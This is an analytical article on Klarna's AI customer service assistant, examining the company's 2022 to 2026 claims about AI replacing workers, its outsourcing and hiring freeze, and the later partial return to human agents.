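# Klarna as a case study in debates on AI-driven job displacement

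## What Klarna did and said, 2022 to 2026

Klarna is a Swedish payments company founded in 2005. Its main business is "buy now, pay later" loans, which are short-term, mostly interest-free loans that let shoppers delay payment. It also holds a Swedish banking licence. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, Klarna has about 118 million active consumers and 966,000 merchants in 26 countries. Its chief executive, co-founder Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has made most of its public statements about AI and jobs.

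In February 2024 Klarna announced that the AI customer service chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fifteen months later Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was recruiting human agents again. People who think AI already replaces workers cite the first statement, and people who warn against automating too early cite the second. Displacement here means the loss of paid work because a machine now does it. An employer can displace people by dismissing them, by ending a contract with the firm that employs them, or by never advertising a job it would otherwise have filled. Only dismissals are easy to observe, and most of the argument about Klarna concerns the other two.

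### Three groups of workers

Klarna's employees are the people on its own payroll, and they alone make up its headcount.

Klarna's outsourced customer service agents are employed by its suppliers, so a supplier can lose work from Klarna without any change in Klarna's headcount. In Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*, Filippa Bolz, Klarna's policy and communications lead, said the suppliers were four or five large companies that together had over 650,000 employees and served thousands of clients.

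In 2025, Klarna began contracting customer service agents directly. These agents, many of them Klarna customers, work flexible remote shifts. Writers who say Klarna fired 700 workers and then rehired them have usually treated all these groups of workers as one.

### Layoffs, outsourcing and a hiring freeze, 2022 to 2023

On 23 May 2022 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna would lay off about 700 of its 7,000 staff. The BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession* reports his reasons as the war in Ukraine, inflation, weaker consumer sentiment, a volatile stock market and a likely recession; AI was not among them. Klarna's annual operating loss had just quadrupled to 6.58 billion kronor, about £540 million.

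In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview from early 2024, Siemiatkowski said that the 2022 reduction affected around 800 people, none of them customer service agents. A public spreadsheet for recruiters, which more than 550 departing employees signed in 2022, offers a partial check. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, went through 497 of the roles on it and counted 90 people in recruitment, 89 in technology, 82 in business development and operations, and 41 in marketing. These counts are consistent with Siemiatkowski's claim, but they leave almost 200 people in no stated department, and the list was voluntary.

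Klarna employed customer service staff in 2022 and moved them out the following year. Sifted reported that Klarna had offered 250 customer service employees in Germany and Sweden a transfer on equal terms to Foundever, an outsourcing company, and that the old roles would no longer exist for those who declined. Klarna said at the time that most of the team would stay. *Klarna’s Quiet Second Leg*, published by the outsourcing trade site Outsource Accelerator, dates the transfer to August 2023 and puts the eventual total at 750 roles.

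The rest went in a second round of about 500 jobs worldwide, which Outsource Accelerator described as a move to partners such as Foundever and the consultancy Accenture. Payments Dive reported that the round affected ten countries and mainly involved customer service and case handling. A Klarna spokesperson told Payments Dive that the people affected would keep their roles and salaries. The process looked more like a layoff in the United States, where Klarna formally notified Ohio officials that it was outsourcing customer service, fraud prevention and other functions, and that 102 employees would lose their jobs with the company around 23 December 2023.

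A few months later, Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna did not employ customer service agents, but this arrangement was very recent. Hundreds of jobs had come off Klarna's headcount before the AI assistant launched, and people at other companies were still doing the work.

Klarna also stopped recruiting for all roles except engineering in the autumn of 2023; Siemiatkowski gives the month as October. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) quotes the approach as "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out." From then on, Klarna shrank mainly by natural attrition, meaning that people left by choice and the company did not replace them. About 20% of its employees leave in a typical year, Siemiatkowski said in an interview that Fortune (2025) revisited, so a hiring freeze reduces headcount quickly. Whether this counts as displacement depends on why the company leaves the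 posts empty. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023, though it had begun to influence recruitment decisions.

### The claims of February 2024

Klarna published the AI assistant's first results on Tuesday 27 February 2024, after one month of service. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer profile on the developer's website, lists them:

- 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats
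- the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents
- customer satisfaction scores on par with human agents
- more accurate handling of errands, with a 25% drop in repeat inquiries
- errands resolved in less than 2 minutes, against 11 minutes before
- an estimated $40 million improvement in Klarna's profit in 2024

The assistant was available around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Every figure on the list comes from Klarna, and Gizmodo noted at the time that Siemiatkowski had not explained how the company calculated them.

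The 700 figure measures workload in full-time equivalents, not the number of people dismissed. Two people on half-time contracts count as one full-time equivalent. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. Seven hundred is less than a quarter of 3,000, yet the assistant was handling two-thirds of the chats. The most likely explanation is that it handled the short, simple ones, or that agents had spent much of their time on calls and long-running cases that were never chats. Either way, the assistant took on less than two-thirds of the human work.

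Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its customer service suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. The figure was therefore a forecast, made with ten months of the year left. The saving would come from supplier contracts, not from Klarna's payroll.

Bolz told Gizmodo that Klarna had made no cuts as a consequence of launching the assistant, and that when a client such as Klarna needs less support, its suppliers move those agents to work for another company. Siemiatkowski made the same point on X. This is plausible for firms of that size, but neither gave figures for what happened to the agents. The February figures are compatible with any mix of agents being reassigned, agents being let go, and suppliers hiring fewer new people. The last two are both displacement, though reduced hiring is less visible.

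### The two figures of 700

In the announcement, Klarna said its assistant did the work of 700 people, about as many as it had laid off in 2022. Fast Company pointed out the match almost at once, according to Gizmodo, and Klarna replied that the assistant was "in no way connected" to the earlier cuts. Siemiatkowski complained to CBS News that people had conflated "two totally separate things".

News outlets continued to link Klarna's 2022 layoffs to AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* goes on to say that AI does all of their work. A year later, Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* said Klarna laid people off in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". In August 2026, a Polish telecoms site ran *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees") (Chum, 2026), with a summary that ties the dismissals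 to AI in customer service.

The dates rule out the claim that Klarna's AI assistant replaced the employees it laid off in 2022. Klarna announced the layoffs in May 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the assistant went live more than a year after that. The 2022 figure also counts Klarna's own employees, many of them recruiters and engineers, whereas the 2024 figure measures an amount of work that suppliers' staff had been doing. If Siemiatkowski's later figure of 800 layoffs is right, the two numbers do not match either.

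### From the 2,000 target to the stock market

In August 2024 Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times that inside Klarna "we speak directionally about 2,000" employees, with no specific deadline. The company then had 3,800. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, understood that Klarna was leaving most vacancies unfilled and did not plan a round of layoffs to speed up the reduction. The target covered Klarna's own employees, such as those in marketing, but not the outsourced agents.

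By December 2024, the claims Klarna's chief executive made about AI went beyond customer service. He had let an AI-generated version of himself present the company's quarterly results. In an interview of 12 December, carried in Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), he explained that he did this to prove AI could ultimately replace all jobs. He also said he believed AI could already do every human job, including his own. *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) quotes him calling the prospect of his own work becoming unnecessary "gloomy". Klarna's own use of AI was more limited. In the December interview, he said about 200 of its 3,500 employees used AI for their core work.

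On 14 March 2025 Klarna (2025) announced that it had filed a Form F-1, the document that a foreign company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the American public. Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new listings, records 3,422 employees at that point. The filing sets out several years of costs, and the newsletter Fintech Takes soon used it to question how much of Klarna's saving on customer service came from AI.

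The partial reversal came on 8 May 2025, when Bloomberg published an interview in which Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The AI assistant stayed in service. The new agents, the first of those contracted directly, would log in and work remotely in what he called "an Uber-type of setup". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still outsourced. *After AI offensive*, from the German technology site heise, described a small pilot group, with students and people in rural areas as likely recruits, and pointed out that Klarna's customers had never had to rely on AI alone. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* described the plan as a change from outsourcing to insourcing.

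Within a week, in an interview that PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO* reported, Siemiatkowski again credited AI with helping to cut Klarna's staff by 40%. But Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* reports that he blamed the losses behind the cuts partly on his own overhiring.

Klarna's efforts to put more people in customer service continued into the autumn of 2025. *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) relayed a Business Insider report, based on three employees' accounts, that the company had moved marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service. Klarna then listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 10 September 2025 at $40 a share, which valued it at about $15 billion. In October it advertised a role in Sweden, *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant (Fully Remote)* (2025).

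### Since the listing

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski raised the estimate of the assistant's work from 700 to 853 full-time equivalents and put the saving at around $60 million, as CXM (2025) reported from the company's earnings call. The increase is hard to interpret on its own because the estimate would rise if the assistant could handle harder questions or if more customers asked easy ones, and Klarna's customer base was growing.

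In February 2026, Siemiatkowski put a date on the earlier target. He said on a podcast that Klarna would go from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, and that he foresaw no layoffs, only natural attrition of about 20% a year. Munis, who reported the forecast, also noted that Siemiatkowski expected to keep needing people who deal with large retailers in person. If a fifth of the staff left each year and nobody replaced them, Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees after two years, so a forecast that runs to 2030 allows for a fair amount of hiring.

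For the first quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported customer service and operations costs of $55 million, up from $51 million a year earlier, while revenue grew 44%. For the second quarter, Klarna (2026) reported that these costs were $58 million, also up from $51 million a year earlier, while revenue grew 27%. The category covers more than agents' pay, and the second-quarter release has no staffing figures. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported that headcount had fallen 50% since the beginning of 2022.

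On 17 November 2026, Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers and revenue of just over $1 billion in its third-quarter results. The same day it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops and makes bookings for people over WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) calls it the "Klarna AI-assistant", the same name as the customer service chatbot of 2024. The figures of 700 and 853 refer to the chatbot.

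## Klarna as evidence that AI already replaces workers

Siemiatkowski presented Klarna as evidence that AI was already taking over paid work. In a post on X, quoted by Davies in *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees*, he told decision-makers that "this is happening right now". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put Klarna "at the very forefront" of OpenAI's partners in adopting AI.

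Investors also cited the case. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, interviewed Siemiatkowski on its podcast in 2024. The introduction to the episode, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, describes every company the firm talked to as wanting "the Klarna customer support thing", and the written summary credits Klarna with "replacing 700 full-time contractors". Some journalists made a larger claim. After Klarna's November 2025 results, the summary of Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff* stated that Klarna had "gradually replaced half of its staff with artificial intelligence".

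### Call-centre shares in February 2024

The strongest immediate reaction came from the stock market. On 28 February 2024, the day after Klarna's announcement, shares in Teleperformance, a French call-centre company that Le Monde reported had Klarna as a client, fell by as much as 29.3%, to their lowest level since December 2016. Masoni, Hamel and Turpin reported in *Teleperformance shares plunge on AI disruption concerns* (2024) that two traders and an analyst linked the drop to Klarna. The shares recovered part of the loss the same day. En-Contact, a French trade magazine that called Klarna's press release implausible, put the day's fall at 14% for Teleperformance and 11% for its competitor Concentrix in *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price* (2024). Fisher (2024), in *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears*, found Teleperformance still 16.5% down at the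 close on 4 March.

Seven hundred agents are about 0.1% of the 650,000 people who, according to Klarna, worked for its suppliers. Losing that much business can hardly explain the fall in the shares. Investors presumably expected other clients to follow Klarna, so the fall is evidence of their expectations, not of jobs lost. Teleperformance replied that its current activity gave no grounds for such conclusions. But CGT Teleperformance France, a trade union branch at the company, told members in a May leaflet, *L'intelligence artificielle chez TP* (2024), that Klarna's tool could replace 700 customer advisers, and treated it as one of several threats to their jobs.

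### The argument and its two groups of workers

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI assistant handles most of Klarna's customer service chats.
2. Hundreds of full-time agents used to do that amount of work.
3. Klarna's staff has shrunk by about half.
4. AI has therefore replaced a large part of Klarna's staff.

However, the agents worked for Klarna's suppliers and were not part of the Klarna workforce that shrank by half. Klarna had already moved its own customer service employees to outsourcing companies when the assistant went live, so the assistant cannot be the reason Klarna's headcount kept falling afterwards. Whether AI replaced outsourced agents is a separate question from whether it replaced Klarna's employees, and the evidence on each is quite different.

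### How much of the agents' work the assistant took over

Klarna's AI assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, or about 23% of the 3,000 outsourced agents the company had normally needed. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats, but using that figure as the share of customer service that AI had taken over overstates the share almost threefold.

Part of the gap comes from how agents handle chats. Klarna said that customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve an issue. At that rate, agents dealing with one customer at a time would have needed about 420,000 hours to handle the assistant's 2.3 million conversations. That is a month's work for some 2,600 full-time people, while Klarna's figure was 700. The two figures are consistent if each agent handled nearly four chats at once, and Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that agents often had several open. They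 are also consistent if many of the assistant's conversations were very short, or if customers would not have bothered to start many of them with a human.

The rest of the gap comes from work outside these chats. When a shopper says a parcel never came and the merchant says it was sent, Siemiatkowski said, Klarna has to act as a "small mini court" and send a lot of emails to both sides. A case like that takes far longer than a question about a due date. He also said there were many complex queries the assistant did not yet resolve well. But not all the chats that stayed with humans were difficult. Many of the customers who avoided the assistant typed "Agent" as their first message, he said, often because they had had bad experiences with older chatbots.

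The conversion from chats to workers has also changed. In a 2025 interview excerpted by the news site OODAloop, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 errands per person, compared with 3,300 conversations per person in February 2024. The assistant may have moved on to harder questions, or Klarna may have stopped counting conversations that resolved nothing. The later ratio is more believable, since an agent could match it by handling about two chats at a time. Some of the rise from 700 to 853 full-time equivalents may therefore come from the change in the conversion.

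### Whether outsourced agents lost work

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that nobody had lost their job because of the assistant, "as far as I know, at least". The qualification matters because he did not employ the customer service agents, but Klarna does have ways of finding out about job losses among them. In its annual report for 2025, Klarna describes weekly reviews with its customer service suppliers, yearly visits to their sites and anonymous surveys of their agents.

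Even if he was right and every agent moved to another client's account, some displacement is still likely. An agent who moves from answering Klarna's customers to answering an airline's takes a job the supplier would otherwise have recruited someone else to do. An applicant then loses out because the job is never advertised. Reassignment would be harmless only if the suppliers had more vacancies than they could fill.

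The argument therefore holds in a limited form for outsourced agents. AI took over work that Klarna had been paying people to do, so Klarna bought less of their labour. The number of people who lost pay is unknown.

### Headcount and natural attrition

Klarna's own workforce shrank by 49% in three years. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the filing Klarna made before its stock market listing, as reported by Banking Dive, and the 2025 figure from its annual report. The last column shows how large the workforce would have been if 20% of employees had left every year and Klarna had hired nobody.

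| End of year | Klarna's employees | With 20% leaving each year and no hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| 2025 | 2,795 | 2,830 |

The columns never differ by more than 115 people, so natural attrition at the rate Siemiatkowski describes is enough to produce the whole fall without any dismissals.

The match is only suggestive, because the hiring freeze did not begin until the autumn of 2023. Outsourcing probably explains much of that year's fall. If all 750 customer service roles that Klarna outsourced had left its payroll by December, they would make up almost two-thirds of the 1,175 employees it lost in 2023. The freeze was also not absolute. In 2025, 740 employees left but headcount fell by only 627, so Klarna must have recruited at least 110 people. It was not replacing employees with consultants, whose number also fell,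 from 419 to 354.

The fall in Klarna's headcount is larger, at 60%, if measured from May 2022, when the company had 7,000 employees. But that figure includes the 2022 layoffs, which Klarna announced before ChatGPT existed. More than a third of the 60% fall happened before the end of 2022.

### Whether AI made the freeze affordable

Attrition explains how Klarna shrank but not how it managed without the people who left. Siemiatkowski tends to treat a shrinking headcount as a sign of automation. He told Semafor that he tracks other companies' headcounts on LinkedIn to see how serious their chief executives are about automating work. Klarna's own explanations are more mixed. In the filing, it attributed the fall to a strategic decision to reduce headcount and to efficiency from "leveraging AI in our business". In Windows Central's *Our chatbots perform the tasks of 700 people with better customer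 ratings*, it said more simply that "AI is allowing us to do more with fewer employees". In May 2025, however, Siemiatkowski said the smaller headcount was not solely due to AI, PYMNTS reported. That November, he said on an earnings call that AI was "part of" the explanation.

There is some evidence that AI helped Klarna sustain its hiring freeze. Klarna stopped hiring before it knew how well AI would work, so the first months of the freeze are weak evidence. But if AI had fallen short, the company would eventually have had to hire in large numbers. It went two years without doing so while the value of purchases made through it kept growing. Siemiatkowski also told Semafor that Klarna asks groups of 200 employees where technology could remove inefficiencies, which can leave dozens of people without a role at a time. He said these people go "on the bench" until a colleague resigns, and 80%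 of them find a new position within days. If that is accurate, technology was eliminating posts, and attrition let Klarna avoid dismissals.

Other explanations also fit. Klarna had overhired, by Siemiatkowski's own account, and an overstaffed company can lose people for a while without needing to replace them. Klarna also sold a business, Klarna Checkout, in 2024. AI was in wide use by then, but it is hard to tell how much employees relied on it. Klarna said in the filing that 96% of employees used generative AI in some way in August 2024, but that only about 200 people used it for their core work in December.

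Klarna's own list of savings is the most telling evidence. Martin Peers of The Information found in the filing $39 million saved by the AI assistant in 2024, two marketing savings of about $2.5 million each in the first quarter of that year, and $4.8 million from a tool that automated an engineering task. Only the engineering tool clearly replaced work by Klarna's own employees. At Klarna's average pay, $4.8 million covers roughly 20 to 40 people, while headcount fell by 930 that year. The list may have been only a set of examples, but a company that wanted to show investors what AI had done for it would have had good reason to include any larger savings on its own staff that it could document. AI probably helped Klarna maintain its hiring freeze, but the claim that it replaced half the staff goes well beyond the evidence.

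Klarna's wage bill fell far less than its headcount. On the November 2025 earnings call, Klarna (2025) reported that headcount had fallen by about 47% and that average pay had risen from $126,000 to $232,000, which together imply a wage bill only about 2% lower. Siemiatkowski explained the rise in pay as a promise to share the gains from AI with employees. Some of the rise probably comes from a change in who works there, because average pay goes up when customer service staff and recruiters leave and engineers stay, even if nobody gets a raise. Klarna says in its annual report that engineers make up a growing share of its workforce.

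### Costs before and after the assistant

Klarna's customer service and operations costs were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Alex Johnson, who writes the newsletter Fintech Takes, pointed out that they fell by $47 million in the year before Klarna launched its AI assistant and by only $37 million in the year after. If generative AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger drop to come after the launch.

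One possible reply is that Klarna was already using AI in 2023. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that before the chatbot, one of Klarna's teams had built a "co-pilot" tool that helped employees settle disputes between shoppers and merchants. Within about two months of its introduction, it had cleared a backlog that had always been there. Some of the $47 million may therefore be due to AI. But Klarna also outsourced its customer service in 2023, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

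Another reply is that Klarna was growing, so its customer service and operations costs would have risen without the assistant. This is fair, since the $39 million that Klarna says the assistant saved in 2024 slightly exceeds the whole fall in these costs that year, which implies that they would otherwise have stayed about level. But as a share of revenue, these costs still fell more in 2023 (about five percentage points) than in 2024 (about three).

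Klarna measured the $40 million saving it announced in February 2024 against its own budget for suppliers, so a generous budget would make the saving larger. The figure also leaves out the cost of building and running the assistant. Customer Experience Dive later reported that the assistant "has saved" $60 million, which could mean since the launch or in a year. If it is a total since the launch, only about $21 million of it belongs to the first nine months of 2025 and the savings had slowed, but if it is a yearly rate, they had grown by half. Customer service and operations costs stopped falling, with Klarna spending $51 million in each of the first two quarters of 2025, the same rate as in 2024.

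Klarna prefers a broader comparison, between revenue and operating expenses. Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025) reported that revenue rose 108% from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, while operating expenses rose only 2%. Klarna attributed the improvement to AI in its *Q3 25 Earnings Press Release* (2025). Klarna (2026) then reported that revenue rose 104% and operating expenses fell 8% from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

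This record is impressive, and hard to explain if Klarna's employees were no more productive than before. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work there is to do. In 2024 Klarna's revenue grew 24%, while the value of purchases made through it grew 14%. A lender can also earn more from each customer without needing many more staff by offering longer loans that carry interest, as Klarna has been doing. Starting the comparison in 2022 also makes the improvement look larger, because Klarna was still carrying the costs of its overhiring that year. Most of the savings came from outside customer service. Between 2022 and 2024, total operating expenses fell by 47 percentage points as a share of revenue, with customer service and operations contributing eight of those points and sales and marketing contributing 16.

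Klarna's revenue per employee is even weaker evidence that AI replaces workers. It reached $1.24 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, 3.6 times its 2022 level, but Klarna raised it by moving customer service off its own payroll.

### The stock market listing as a motive

Klarna made most of these claims while it was preparing to go public. Investors had valued it at $45.6 billion in 2021 and at $6.7 billion a year later. By December 2024, when Klarna had confidentially filed for a listing, analysts' estimates had recovered to about $14.6 billion, according to Fortune. A company that uses AI to grow without hiring is easier to sell to investors than a lender that overhired and then cut back. Johnson calls going public "primarily, a storytelling exercise", and he found another example in the same filing. Klarna reported a net profit of $21 million for 2024, its first profitable year by his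 account, but this included a $171 million gain from selling Klarna Checkout.

The people who spread the story often had a stake in it too. OpenAI was selling the technology. Sequoia had invested in both OpenAI and Klarna, and Siemiatkowski said this connection helped him get a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, where he offered Klarna as a test customer.

Klarna's motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount its figures for full-time equivalents and savings, which are management estimates. It is less of a reason to doubt the headcount and operating costs, which come from Klarna's accounts, where an error would have legal consequences. Even the estimates were modest once Klarna had to put them in a filing. Peers called the savings "measly" beside total expenses of $2.9 billion, and a company that was making them up would presumably have chosen larger ones. The story also did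 not support the share price for long. By March 2026 Klarna had lost almost two-thirds of its market value since the listing, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna’s Post-IPO Lockup Period Expires for Early Investors* (2026), and investors were worried about its lack of profit.

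## Klarna as a warning against automating too early

Since May 2025, people who warn against replacing workers with AI too early have also cited Klarna. On 8 May, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that he had taken cost-cutting too far. A syndicated copy of the interview, The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted Klarna to be clear to customers "that there will be always a human if you want".

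Siemiatkowski did not say what "this" referred to. Bloomberg took it to mean Klarna's AI strategy. But Bloomberg reported in the same article that Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations during its lean years, and in his next sentence Siemiatkowski talked about "investing in the quality of the human support". He could have been complaining about the chatbot, the outsourced agents, or both. A podcast interview later that month suggests he meant the agents. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, quotes him as saying that customer service had historically relied on outsourced agents with "limited product knowledge" who "followed rigid templates".

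Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News in 2024 that customers should still be able to reach a human. Klarna was also not returning to hiring in general. In the Bloomberg interview, he expected natural attrition to shrink the company from about 3,000 employees to about 2,500 within a year.

### The directly contracted agents

The pilot began with two agents. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that they could set their own schedules and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Clare Nordstrom, a Klarna spokesperson, told Customer Experience Dive that the company was looking for "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs" who would also give feedback on its products. Klarna hoped agents like these would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced ones, so the plan could succeed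 without humans doing more customer service work.

By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting agents from its own customers. Customer Experience Dive reported that Siemiatkowski, on the podcast *20VC*, compared the work to driving for Uber for a while. He said that enthusiastic customers who already knew the product could log in and earn extra money, and that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He gave no satisfaction score, and it is unclear how many agents had joined. Reducing Klarna's reliance on outsourcing was still a long-term plan.

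Siemiatkowski also described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". He compared this to furniture, where factory production made people value handmade pieces more. The technology site ITPro objected to the "VIP" label because it suggested a two-tier service, with ordinary customers left to a chatbot. Siemiatkowski has said that everyone who wants a human should get one, so whether the objection holds depends on how easy Klarna makes it to reach one.

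### What the critics say

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive in November 2025 that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" without considering the longer-term effect on customers. She called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She argued that a company sees the savings immediately, while customers fed up with poor service leave later. She said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle nuanced questions, and that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. She also suspected that Klarna had wanted to look efficient before its stock market listing.

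Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group drew a general rule from the case, telling Customer Experience Dive that companies should automate routine questions but always leave customers an easy path to a human. CX Today wrote in 2026 that containment, the share of conversations an AI system finishes without passing them to a person, is an incomplete measure of quality. One reason is that a customer who gives up can count as contained.

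None of these critics argues that AI cannot do customer service work. Leggett expects companies to fully automate simple inquiries. In announcing a September 2026 webinar with her, Forrester predicted that AI would eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Her criticism of Klarna is therefore poor evidence that these jobs are safe.

The evidence that customers were unhappy is thin. Leggett gave no figures for the complaints. Ivanova reported that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found it "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's documentation and quickly passed him to human support. But he praised it for not making things up. This was one person's test of an early version, and it suggests that the tool was limited but that customers could easily reach a person. Leggett's point about institutional knowledge is stronger, but it fits the outsourcing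 of 2023 better than the launch of the assistant, because most of Klarna's own customer service staff had left its payroll by the time the assistant launched.

In September 2025, Fisher treated Klarna's transfer of other staff into customer service as part of a U-turn. The employees who were sources for the story said the company had first told people their roles were "no longer a priority" and then put them in a talent pool. That could mean Klarna was short of human agents, but the pool also resembles the "bench" that Siemiatkowski had described to Semafor, where employees without a role wait for a vacancy. Nobody has reported how many people moved, so the transfers are weak evidence of a service crisis.

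### Klarna's reply

Klarna denied that it was retreating from AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first" and that the company would continue not to replace employees who left. The freelance customer service agents were the exception to this policy.

A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski told Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, that the headlines about a pullback were wrong. The assistant was handling about 1.3 million inquiries a month, which he equated to the work of 800 people, up from 700. It could also now tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, which it could not do at launch. Siemiatkowski said it was "eating up into level-two support", meaning the cases that front-line agents pass to more experienced colleagues. Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations that it had previously outsourced.

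He was right that Klarna was still using the assistant and that it still handled two-thirds of the chats. The claim that it was getting more work is harder to check, because the monthly chat count was lower than in its first month. The claim relies on Klarna's own estimate of full-time equivalents and on examples of harder tasks. Even if it is correct, the assistant could still be doing some of that work badly.

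### Did Klarna fire 700 people and hire them back?

In the most common retelling, Klarna fired 700 people, its AI failed, and it had to hire them back. By autumn 2026, Klarna was a standard example in articles about the "AI boomerang", a nickname for companies rehiring after AI-related job cuts. The summary of IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna among companies that are rehiring "after AI systems failed to deliver expected results". Bussewitz (2026) wrote more carefully for the Associated Press that Klarna "began recruiting" human representatives again, but the article is about companies that rehire people they laid off, so readers could easily assume that Klarna did the same.

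All three parts of the retelling are wrong:

- **Klarna fired 700 people.** The figure of 700 measures work that suppliers' agents had been doing, and the layoffs of 2022 came before the assistant existed.
- **The AI failed.** The assistant stayed in service, and Klarna gave it harder questions.
- **Klarna hired them back.** The pilot started with two people. Klarna was looking for students, professionals and its own customers, and there is no sign that it sought out former agents.

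The story is partly true. Klarna's chief executive said that quality had suffered, and the company started recruiting human agents again. Hundreds of customer service employees had also left Klarna's payroll, but through outsourcing in 2023. It would be more accurate to say that Klarna outsourced its human support, automated part of it, and later decided that it wanted more control over the rest.

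Siemiatkowski's account has also become simpler over time. In 2024 he said that nobody had lost their job because of the assistant, but added "as far as I know". He dropped that qualification on *20VC* in February 2026. In a Semafor podcast that June, *Klarna’s Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Agentic Commerce, Credit Cards, & Financing Everything* (2026), he attributed the fall in headcount from about 6,000 to 2,700 to natural attrition, leaving out the jobs that Klarna outsourced.

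### Klarna's satisfaction figures

Klarna does not appear to have published any data that show service getting worse before May 2025 or recovering afterwards. Its public claims all describe satisfaction as steady or high:

- In February 2024, Klarna (2024) put the assistant's satisfaction score on par with that of human agents.
- In May 2025, Klarna told investors that satisfaction had held steady after the launch, while customer service costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, as Customer Experience Dive reported.
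- In November 2025, Klarna again called the assistant's score "on-par" with a human agent's, and Siemiatkowski cited a net promoter score of 73 for the company, according to Customer Experience Dive.
- In February 2026, Siemiatkowski made his "through the roof" remark about the directly contracted agents.

The net promoter score measures how willing customers are to recommend a company, so it reflects Klarna's interest-free loans as well as its customer service. In May 2025 Nordstrom also cited an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, but these may not be new measurements. Klarna's announcement after the assistant's first month included the same 25% drop and a fall from 11 minutes to 2, which is an improvement of 82%. The drop in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because customers may have stopped asking after getting an answer or after giving up.

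In the same month that Siemiatkowski conceded "lower quality", Klarna told investors that its quality was "consistently high". Geller told Customer Experience Dive that the scores had held steady because Klarna had automated the easy, high-volume questions. In that case, average satisfaction can hold up even if customers with difficult problems get worse service.

This also weakens the claim that the assistant is as good as a human. March reported that Siemiatkowski told the podcast AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while customers tend to be more satisfied when a skilled agent handles complex problems. If the assistant gets the easier questions and only matches the human average, it may well be worse than a human at the same question. To find out, Klarna would have to randomly assign similar questions to the assistant and to human agents and compare the scores. It has not reported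 such a test.

### What went wrong

Klarna has relied on its AI assistant for most of its chats since 2024, which is evidence against the lesson that AI could not do the work, at least for simple questions. Siemiatkowski admitted in 2024 that the assistant could not yet resolve many complex queries well, but Klarna had left much of that work with human agents.

Another possibility is that AI did the work at lower quality. This is plausible, given the complaints about generic answers and the fact that the assistant only matched the human average on easier questions. Klarna kept the assistant, but a company might keep a mediocre chatbot that saves it money. No public data confirm or rule out a decline in quality.

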